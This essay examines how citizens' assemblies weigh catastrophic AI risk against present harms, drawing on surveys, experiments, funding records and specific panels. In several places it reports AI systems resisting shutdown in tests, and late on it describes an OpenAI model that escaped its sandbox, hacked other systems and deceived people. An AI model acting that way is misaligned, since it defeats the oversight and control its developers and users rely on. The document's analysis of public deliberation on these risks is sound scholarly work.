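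When an assembly has to shorten a list, its task is much closer to the ranking exercise. If the Swiss members had placed loss of control sixth among their eight clusters, it would have just missed the final five. An average rank can also hide strong support. In that exercise, participants disagreed more about where to put extinction than about any other issue, so some must have placed it near the top and others near the bottom. Procedures designed to find broad agreement favour subjects that nearly everyone considers fairly important, such as education.

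### A probability that jurors cannot check

Suppose a jury has room for one more recommendation. It can address either catastrophic risk from AI or a present harm that will certainly kill 80,000 people. One way to compare them is by expected deaths, the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that it happens. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the calculation is

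8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths,

which is 100 times the present harm. If the chance is 1 in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, a tenth of the present harm. The two are equal at 1 in 100,000. The ranking therefore depends on which side of 1 in 100,000 the true probability lies, and the jurors have no way to check.

They would also need to know how much their recommendation would help. A rule that removed a tenth of the risk would prevent 800,000 expected deaths at the higher probability and 800 at the lower one. If a cheap repair to a machine would save the 80,000 people, the jury might reasonably prefer the repair even at the higher probability, because its result would be certain.

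Parfit's argument offers a way to deal with the uncertainty. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives. Even a 1 in a million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, far more than would be lost to the present harm. But jurors would have to accept that preventing future people from existing is a loss comparable to killing people now, and they cannot check the 10¹⁶ figure either.

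Jurors can examine evidence about present harms much more easily than evidence about catastrophic risk. They can read the court papers in a wrongful arrest, question the police officer who relied on the software and ask how often it makes mistakes. For loss of control, a witness can show them laboratory tests in which AI systems resist being shut down, but estimating the probability of catastrophe from those tests takes a long chain of argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects examples of the reasoning on both sides. Some speakers argue that failures of AI safety would be irreversible and that humanity usually reacts only to immediate crises, so waiting would be too late. Others attribute the fear to fiction and culture, and one attributes it to men's anxiety about their status. A jury cannot test claims about other people's motives, and if the first group is right, conclusive evidence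 will come too late to be useful.

People's estimates of these risks also change easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a single event at Harvard University. Estimates changed less among people who already knew the subject well. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and Coleman and colleagues found much lower estimates among Americans, with a median of 5% for extinction from any cause within a century. A survey of 80 experts on extinction found a similar median of 6%.

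Even a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, many times more than needed to decide the invented jury's choice. Yet most of the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' study did not think extinction likely enough to be society's top priority. The Americans' median threshold for making it the top priority was a 30% chance. Chinese participants gave a median estimate of 15% and a threshold of 40%. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore only part of the explanation, because people do not seem to set priorities by multiplying their own estimates by the number of deaths.

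Coleman and colleagues tried to change this in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by deciding how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. When they then answered the same question about extinction, their median answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% among the other participants. But when they weighed extinction against health care, education and three other issues, they gave it no more priority than the other participants did. In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values and practised on examples, such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training.

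Over four days of discussion, an assembly member could hear an argument that a short online lesson did not contain. Still, organisers seem unlikely to bring catastrophic risk into recommendations by teaching people to do the calculation. It would also be reasonable to distrust the calculation, since an estimate that drops by more than half after 15 minutes of training is a poor basis for public policy.

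### Someone to ask and something to ask for

A recommendation has to be addressed to someone who can act on it. When the EPFL AI Center asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% of respondents named the Swiss government and 27% did not know. The assembly asked for a federal office, help from trade unions with retraining, and changes to unemployment insurance. These requests concern institutions that already exist in Switzerland or that its government could easily create. But the most capable AI systems come from American and Chinese companies, which the Swiss parliament cannot order to stop training a model.

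Members could have made a recommendation even though Switzerland has no authority over those companies. On copyright, they asked for protection under both national and international legal frameworks, and most of the companies that train AI on books and pictures are foreign too. They could have asked Switzerland to press for a treaty on the most powerful systems, especially as they listed diplomacy among the Swiss values that should guide policy. The Belgian panel had called for global agreements on AI a year earlier. People also tend to believe that governments can do something about dangers on this scale. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, participants rated governments' ability to reduce the risk of extinction at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for companies and 3.0 for ordinary citizens.

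A more convincing explanation is that members of an assembly already know the tools for dealing with present harms. They know what a tax, a label, a course and a police unit are, and can imagine applying them to AI. The tools for preventing loss of control are less familiar. A government might license the training of very large models, require tests of whether a system can be shut down without resisting, or require companies to report when a model evades its controls. These measures are as concrete as a tax on companies that destroy jobs, but members would have had to invent them or hear about them from a witness.

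The pressure to be practical then works against any concern that lacks a familiar remedy. Swiss members had to state their objectives in operational terms and make a fixed number of proposals for society and for policymakers. To fit a request to limit AI's autonomy into this format, they would have had to answer hard questions, such as which decisions AI may make alone, who checks, and what happens to a company that breaks the rule. The request may have ended up in the preamble because such precision wasn't required there. The Collective Intelligence Project had been stricter in its survey with OpenAI, removing statements it considered impossible to act on.

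Organisers have good reason to press for specific recommendations, since officials can easily ignore vague ones. The Swiss results also show that a familiar remedy is not enough to produce a recommendation. Laws against discrimination are well established, and jurors elsewhere have called for unbiased data and independent audits, but the Swiss wrote no separate proposal on bias. Survey respondents had been less concerned about bias than about any of the other five problems, so members may have cared less about it. They may also have cared less about loss of control, despite the survey results, if the 40 who attended differed from the rest of the respondents.

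### Nordmann's objection and the example of climate change

All of this assumes that an assembly should consider catastrophic risk if it can. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, gave a reason to doubt this before the present dispute about AI began. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised scholars of nanotechnology ethics for debating brain implants and immortality that engineers had no idea how to produce.

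Nordmann criticised arguments that start with a technology that might exist one day ("if") and move to a consequence that demands attention now ("then"). By the end, people have forgotten that the technology was only a possibility. For example, it is reasonable to say that if humans ever conquered ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder. Nordmann criticised both the enthusiasts who welcome such futures and the critics who condemn them, because both treat the imagined technology as if it were on its way.

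Part of his objection was that ethical concern is "a scarce resource", which people should not squander on incredible futures when technologies already under development need their attention. This applies especially to a citizens' assembly, which has only a few days. The more time its members spend on extinction, the less they have to discuss matters such as the software their local hospital is about to buy.

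Nordmann also thought that such arguments reverse the burden of proof. He quoted Bostrom's claim that anyone who describes 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that this treats a lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to prepare for it. He thought the sensible response was to find out what researchers can actually do.

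One reply is that assemblies already handle risks that lie decades ahead. Members of the British climate assembly discussed how to reach net zero emissions by 2050, and nobody dismissed their work as speculation. If ordinary people can make recommendations about the climate their grandchildren will live in, a danger's distance is not enough reason to keep it off the agenda.

Nordmann anticipated the comparison with global warming. He argued that it differs from his examples because the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible. Global warming also doesn't depend on a scientific breakthrough or entirely new capabilities. The important questions are whether present trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them, and people can investigate both now. The comparison is weaker still because, according to a review by Van Valkengoed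 and colleagues, most people no longer regard climate change as distant.

The climate assemblies also had an easier task than the hypothetical jury with one recommendation left. Parliament had already written the net zero target into law, so assembly members did not have to estimate the probability of disaster. They could spend their time on cars, heating and food, which they knew a good deal about. An assembly on loss of control would have no such target unless a government first decided how much risk was acceptable, or asked the members to decide.

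But Nordmann's contrast is a weaker objection to concern about AI than it was in 2007. At that time, researchers could only imagine human-level AI, as they could only imagine immortality. Now they can measure how capable AI systems are, how quickly the systems are improving and whether they resist correction in tests. Nordmann approved of questions like these about present trends. Whether the trends lead to catastrophe still depends on capabilities that systems may not yet have, so loss of control falls somewhere between global warming and the futures he considered incredible.

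He also suggested that it is better to ask why people should now accept a particular promise of a technological future than to ask what the future will bring. A jury could ask this of a company that plans to build superintelligence, and also ask what the company is doing today to keep such a system under control, without first agreeing on the probability of failure.

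## The charge that safety-minded organisers inflate speculative risks

Nordmann's complaint that people waste scarce ethical concern on incredible futures returned in 2023 with an added accusation about motives. In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Price (2024) recounts in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

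*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects similar statements. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted full attention on present problems, which would be surprising if talk of extinction served technology companies.

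AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, is a milder critic. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence when existing models already need urgent governance. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction draws attention away from poorer countries, where AI is already doing damage, and gives the example of online misinformation in Kenya.

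These critics mostly targeted newspapers, companies and governments. Applied to public deliberation, their charge contains three claims that need different evidence: that wealthy funders buy attention for extinction risk, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and that one-sided events manufacture alarm.

### Who pays for attention to extinction?

Donors who worry about extinction spend money to change how people think about AI. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter three years earlier, launched an advertising campaign in five American states. The campaign will cost up to $8 million, according to the institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026). Two months later the institute announced a $250,000 grant, the *AI Narrative Project* (2026), to interest storytellers in covering AI safety.

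The institute had also offered up to $5 million for work with the public and groups such as unions and churches, under the title *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*. It described this work as building a movement, suggested large protests as one possible use of the money, and warned that it was unlikely to fund projects that dismissed the risks of powerful AI. Of the 14 projects it lists, three are mainly about stopping or warning against very powerful systems, and at least five concern workers, parents or artists. None appears to be a mini-public. Because applicants knew which conclusion the funder wanted, the programme funded campaigning rather than deliberation.

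Very little of this money has reached the exercises in which catastrophic risk came up. The table covers the clearest cases.

| Exercise | Who funded, commissioned or organised it | How catastrophic risk came up | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA jury, 2018 | DeepMind paid | Jurors asked about it | Absent from their conditions |
| English juries, 2019 | The ICO and a patient safety research centre | Jurors feared that robots might take over | Jurors set the worry aside |
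| Survey with OpenAI, 2023 | The Collective Intelligence Project, with money from One Project | Among the statements that participants compared | Third of 11 kinds of risk; no recommendation of its own |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva | Named in the questionnaire sent out beforehand | A request in the preamble |
| Project Save the World inquiry, 2025 | A peace initiative, whose members paid to take part | The moderator asked about it | Sixth of nine recommendations |

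DeepMind, which funded the RSA's jury, could be counted as safety-minded because its head later signed the extinction statement. But the jurors learned from their briefing that machines with the full range of human abilities were decades away at best, so the briefing does not appear to have inflated the danger.

The 2023 survey has the closest link to safety-minded money. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* explains that the survey was part of a series called Alignment Assemblies, and the Future of Life Institute's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) records a $150,000 grant for that series. The institute published the grant in October, four months after the survey, and does not name the exercises it funded. The Ford Foundation, which has no particular interest in extinction, also supported the Collective Intelligence Project. Its *Core support for the Collective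 Intelligence Project* records $100,000 approved in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project says it relies entirely on charitable donations and currently takes no commercial money.

The Future of Life Institute's $150,000 brought little publicity for extinction risk, if that was the aim. The Collective Intelligence Project left the high ranking for AI takeover out of the summary, although an organiser who wanted to please a safety-minded donor could have included it without exaggerating.

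A second large source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and other donors. It expects to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its main 2026 round. About $1.5 million goes to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The AI & Democracy Foundation receives at least $338,000, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research lab whose Talk to the City software helps organisers consult large groups, receives $312,000. A workshop on AI and public feedback at the University of California, Berkeley, receives $15,000. Together, the foundation, the lab and the workshop account for about 1% of the round. A few other recipients may also do some work on public participation, but including them would not raise this share much.

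Safety-minded donors have more influence over what governments hear. In 2025 the same fund recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, whose poll found overwhelming support for an off switch on the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* lists one for policy work and for "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk [existential risk] community". In 2023 the critics were angry about this kind of influence, and about summits such as Bletchley, where no randomly chosen citizens set the agenda. In Britain, a House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

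Swoboda and colleagues defend the emphasis at Bletchley by arguing that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, much as a climate summit puts global warming ahead of air pollution. This is reasonable, but bias and job losses cross borders too, and the defence does not explain how the organisers chose between global dangers.

The money may also affect mini-publics indirectly. Anyone who wants a citizens' assembly on extinction will probably cite polls showing that people worry about extinction, and safety-minded donors have funded the organisation behind some of those polls. Quinnipiac University's poll on human survival does not have this problem.

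The opposing camp also has wealthy supporters, and foundations on both sides commonly pay to change what is debated. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* announces grants intended partly to shape public conversations about AI. They include $2 million for the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the technology industry, and $500,000 for the Data & Society Research Institute's work on civic engagement and public conversation.

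The nearest thing to an assembly convened by safety-minded organisers was a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes about 90 political, religious and community leaders, none of whom knew who else was coming. Two months later the Future of Life Institute published the resulting declaration. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration's 34 principles fall under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability. The organisers picked the guests, so the declaration cannot show what a cross-section of the public thinks. But most of its themes would also have suited an organiser concerned mainly with present harms.

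### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics had worried about distraction well before the extinction statement. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that writers such as Bostrom had made runaway AI easy to talk about by telling wonderful stories, but doubted that it was the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in 2024 in three experiments with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be similar across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could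 cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

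| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

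A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would pass that threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so they adjusted the P values upwards.

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The only clear effect on views of immediate harms was in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing these harms.

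People on the safety side welcomed the findings. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes had announced them with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom", which does not suggest a bias in favour of the warnings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public discussion should not be a choice between present harms and catastrophic risks.

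However, someone rating risks can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas a jury with one hour left cannot spend the whole hour on each. The participants also read five headlines alone and answered straight away, unlike jurors who spend four days in a room with witnesses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

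Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the institutional version of the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from real harms.

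Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a single year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of catastrophe do. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues also questioned the second premise, replying that attention is not always fixed, though they accepted that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which would do little to prevent extinction.

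One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. His affiliation does not affect whether the arguments are sound, but the choice of examples deserves some suspicion, because a few laws and company statements cannot show where most of the attention went.

The reply about attention is also weaker for a mini-public, which has only a few fixed days, than for a country, which can hire more regulators. Distraction is therefore a real danger for any assembly that discusses extinction. But the charge is wrong about past mini-publics, because they spent almost no time on the subject.

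### Can one event manufacture alarm?

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI would threaten extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience did so for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure his own effect on the audience.

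The figures below are for the 89 people who answered both surveys. The first question was how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies continued largely unimpeded.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the chance at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
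| Agreed strongly | 73% | 85% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The jump in the median makes the shift in people's answers look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. The middle answer moved up one range, which raised the median by 20 points, while the mean rose by only about six. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 went up and six went down.

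This audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. When another team asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5%. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 93% of this audience before Soares spoke. The 96% therefore mostly reflects who attended.

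The results do give some support to the charge of manufactured alarm. After about an hour with one speaker, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Their confidence also rose more than any other group's. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, people who knew a lot and people who knew a little gave similar estimates, but afterwards those who had known a little gave higher ones.

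Kestin did put counterarguments to Soares, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing will understand human values better, but no second speaker defended them. The study also had no comparison group or later survey, so it is unclear whether the newcomers were persuaded or only being polite, and whether they still felt the same way in April.

Learning more about AI safety does not always affect people as it did Kestin and Soares's experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. One explanation for both results is that people move towards the case they heard most recently. This would also explain why the Belgian panel, which heard mostly favourable speakers, came to trust AI more. A one-sided programme can probably reassure people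 as easily as it can alarm them.

Campaigners who have tried to alarm people report that warning of extinction is a poor way to do it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health.

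Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to get round the difficulty. In July 2026 the American research firm played focus groups a scripted case for AI regulation that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced them with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox (a closed computing environment), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and the danger now seemed plausible to them rather than conjectural, as it had in July.

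Engagious recommends starting with jobs, children and privacy, then moving on to the escaped model, and raising catastrophe last. This order is meant to persuade, and an organiser who used it to brief a jury would deserve the critics' suspicion even if every fact in the briefing were true. The groups supported all six policies that Engagious described to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner may not need to alarm people about it to win their support.

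### A peace group's inquiry

Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" is a better test of how safety-minded organisers affect an agenda, because its members produced recommendations. They met weekly for five weeks from late October 2025, after preparing at home with articles and videos. The organisers wanted to choose members by lot but could not. Fifteen people paid to register, and eight took part in the public final session, including a climate scientist, two wildlife specialists and a scholar of violent video games.

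The moderator, Metta Spencer, openly expressed a point of view. According to the transcript in Peace Magazine, Spencer began by asking whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity and called one member "the only dissenting voice", though that member denied dissenting. Spencer introduced loss of control as "the biggest Biggie of all" and explained at length why a machine with any goal would resist being turned off. Spencer mentioned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in this explanation but did not endorse its position.

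The nine recommendations in Peace Magazine begin with the energy and water that data centres use, followed by unemployment. Human control over AI comes sixth. Members wrote that they would ideally pause development until designers could make AI safer, but called this unrealistic. They did not say they had ranked the list, so its order may not reflect importance.

The first recommendation is the most telling because it concerns energy, which was not among Spencer's questions. When Spencer asked how worried members were about machines escaping human control, Rose Dyson, the video games scholar, replied that they should be very worried, then immediately raised the issue of data centres taking people's water and power. Spencer admitted that the subject should have been on the list from the start. A member was thus able to raise a present harm during a discussion about extinction, and the group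 put it at the top of its recommendations.

Spencer more clearly influenced the group's support for a permanent global citizens' assembly on AI. Spencer proposed it near the end, while conceding that a moderator should not do so. Members liked the idea, and it takes up most of the last two recommendations. Eight like-minded people are not a guide to how a jury would behave, but in this group the convenor had more success promoting assemblies than fear of extinction.

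### Is the risk still speculative?

Price thinks that critics who dismiss the danger as hypothetical overlook a basic principle of risk management, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that might kill everyone. By this standard, critics would have to be almost certain that the danger isn't real before they could dismiss it.

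The principle sets out when organisers may ignore a danger, but not how probable the danger is or how many of an assembly's hours it should get.

Price accepts that estimates of the danger from AI are imprecise and contested, but points out that NASA's engineers had no large trials to rely on either. One might also object that any risk, however tiny, would demand attention if somebody claimed a big enough disaster. Price finds this objection reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The AI researchers' median of 5%, for example, is 500,000 times the airline figure.

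The escape that Engagious described to its focus groups is a different kind of evidence because it happened. It bears on a common reassurance, which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, offered in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI system trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that such arguments underestimate what a superintelligence could do, and note that Schmidt has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. Their reply depends on a machine that nobody had built, but the model that escaped was real, so hacking and deception are no longer just hypothetical abilities.

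However, one escape is weak evidence about the probability of catastrophe. Loss of control in the full sense also requires that people cannot easily regain control, and the incident does not show that. It also does not show how a model that can hack other computers would go on to cause mass death.

Experts cannot settle the matter for a jury either. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the leading AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one group of experts must be fundamentally wrong. Price argues that those who dismiss the danger should bear the heavier burden of proof, because a mistake by them would do far more harm.

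Any particular probability of extinction, including the Harvard audience's 70%, is still speculative, but the claim that an AI system can break out of its sandbox, hack other systems and deceive people no longer is. An organiser could include the escape in a jury's briefing without inflating the risks, as long as the jurors also learned how far it was from a catastrophe and how widely experts disagree about the rest.

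## The charge that ethics-minded organisers exclude catastrophic risk

Few people have argued in print that ethics-minded organisers keep catastrophic risk out of public deliberations. The nearest thing to a published complaint is *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on an effective altruism forum. In February 2025 Missions Publiques, which had helped run the Belgian panel, announced a coalition with Yale and Stanford for citizens' assemblies on AI. The post's writer looked up the programme of a pilot in Paris and found AI safety mentioned only in "a vague and allusive form". The writer predicted that most assemblies outside the United States and Britain would "strongly dilute the topic" and so help to make it invisible.

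The writer's main worry was that a bad result would last. If a world assembly on the climate had met in the early 1970s and decided that air pollution was urgent and climate change was a problem for later, politicians might have cited that conclusion for decades.

But the post's writer does not accuse organisers of bad faith, and reports that some are open to suggestions for the programme. In the writer's experience, members can talk about extinction quite freely once an assembly has started. The writer expected some governments, such as France's, to be hostile to inviting safety-minded speakers, but not to refuse a speaker members had asked for. The post's main remedy is to teach the public more about AI safety, which would make little sense if organisers were suppressing the subject.

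A second post on the same forum, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, discusses which tasks suit an assembly and makes no complaint about exclusion. The opposite charge, that a focus on catastrophic risk excludes other experts, is easier to find. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if "AI safety" comes to mean only catastrophes caused by future systems, experts on present harms will lose their place in political deliberation. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) adds that the emphasis on existential risk may exclude researchers who came to safety from other directions.

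Safety-minded people may have written little about mini-publics because they have given them little attention, which would also explain why so little of their donors' money goes to public participation.

### Exclusion, habit and expertise

An organiser deliberately excludes catastrophic risk when they know somebody wants to discuss it but keep it off the programme because of the topic itself. Most omissions probably have more ordinary causes.

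Habit is one reason catastrophic risk can be left off the agenda. Convenors like to begin with technology that participants already use, so that everyone can join in. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies explain that they opened the People's Panel on AI, a small citizens' jury held in London in 2023, by talking about mobile phones, smart speakers, social media and job application websites. A convenor who starts there can easily spend a day on present harms without having decided whether to discuss extinction.

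Expertise has a similar effect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped research in AI ethics and AI safety, and found that the management of workers by algorithm was mostly an ethics concern, while monitoring a model's written reasoning belonged to safety. An organiser trained in AI ethics will know whom to invite to explain how software schedules warehouse shifts, but may never have met anyone who checks whether a model is planning to deceive its developers.

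Money and time also limit whom organisers can choose. Connected by Data, the British non-profit that Jeni Tennison founded and where Tim Davies directs research, put the People's Panel together in six weeks. Its funders included the Mozilla Foundation and two programmes linked to the University of Cambridge. An organiser in that position will probably rely on people they already know.

Organisers might also leave out catastrophic risk deliberately, even if they take it seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, so an organiser might fear that raising the danger would put people off.

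All of these lead to a final report that omits catastrophic risk, but they call for different responses. If a convenor doesn't know any researchers on loss of control, somebody can suggest one, but a convenor who considers the subject propaganda for technology companies will probably turn the suggestion down.

### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel is the best case for examining the charge, because its organisers had openly criticised the focus on catastrophic risk and they published bulletins throughout the week. The panel responded to the Bletchley summit, which, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, brought long-term risks to the front of the AI safety discussion. Coldicutt (2023), in *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, complained that the government had announced the summit with quotes from five companies and none from academia or civil society. She thought AI safety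 was mainly a question of power that technologists were treating as a technical puzzle.

The consultancy Milltown Partners ran the AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere, from 30 October to 3 November 2023, independently of the government. Connected by Data recalls that its original aim was to discuss AI's effects on society now, "rather than purely existential harms". The word "purely" suggests that the organisers wanted to widen the agenda without removing catastrophic risk from it. Smith (2023), in *AI Fringe*, describes a panel discussion on safety that covered a broad range of risks and "not just the most extreme". Google DeepMind, whose head had signed the extinction statement, was one of the partners.

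Some safety-minded groups met elsewhere. London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* advertised an event next to Bletchley Park, organised by the Existential Risk Observatory and the AI company Conjecture. The two camps could therefore have heard different speakers that week even if nobody was excluded.

The Sortition Foundation recruited the panel by writing to people who had signed up to a mailing list. More than 490 were interested, and the foundation drew 12 by lot, balancing the group by characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and experience of AI. Eleven took part. People who join such a list are probably more interested in public affairs than most, but the group included some who had never knowingly used an AI tool.

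Members first met for two hours on Zoom. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, lists the issues already on their minds: health care, social media, manipulated information, jobs, reliance on AI, and safety. Under safety, they asked how safe AI is and whether it can "get into the wrong hands". Tennison and Davies write that members mainly felt fear at the start. Connected by Data later referred to the public's "uninformed" fears about "robots taking over". The RSA and the Jefferson Center had regarded their jurors' fears in much the same way.

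The panel then spent four days in London. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that on the first day members heard Nick Clegg of Meta, the journalist Madhumita Murgia, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and the member of parliament Chloe Smith. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation then helped them reflect on what they had heard. According to MCTD, a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, Shadbolt said in his session that there is "nothing at home in the circuits" of the most advanced models, which are not conscious and won't become so. His remark does not address loss of control, since a system can resist correction without being conscious, though it may reassure people who imagine a machine that hates them.

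On the second day members tried chatbots and talked to scientists. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, reports that they were surprised that ChatGPT had no information about events after January 2022. A facilitator summed up the effect: "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." But that limit came from when one model had been trained, so members could learn almost nothing from it about how more capable systems might behave.

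The third day's programme is harder to reconcile with deliberate exclusion. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), members watched a recording of the closing session at Bletchley, where working groups reported their conclusions. They also questioned four experts, including an official from DSIT, the department that ran Britain's AI policy, and Jack Stilgoe, a University College London professor who had criticised the focus on existential risk. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reports that Stilgoe was nonetheless "pleasantly surprised" by the breadth of risks in the summit's declaration. Still, none of the 14 speakers and experts named in the bulletins was known mainly for work on loss of control.

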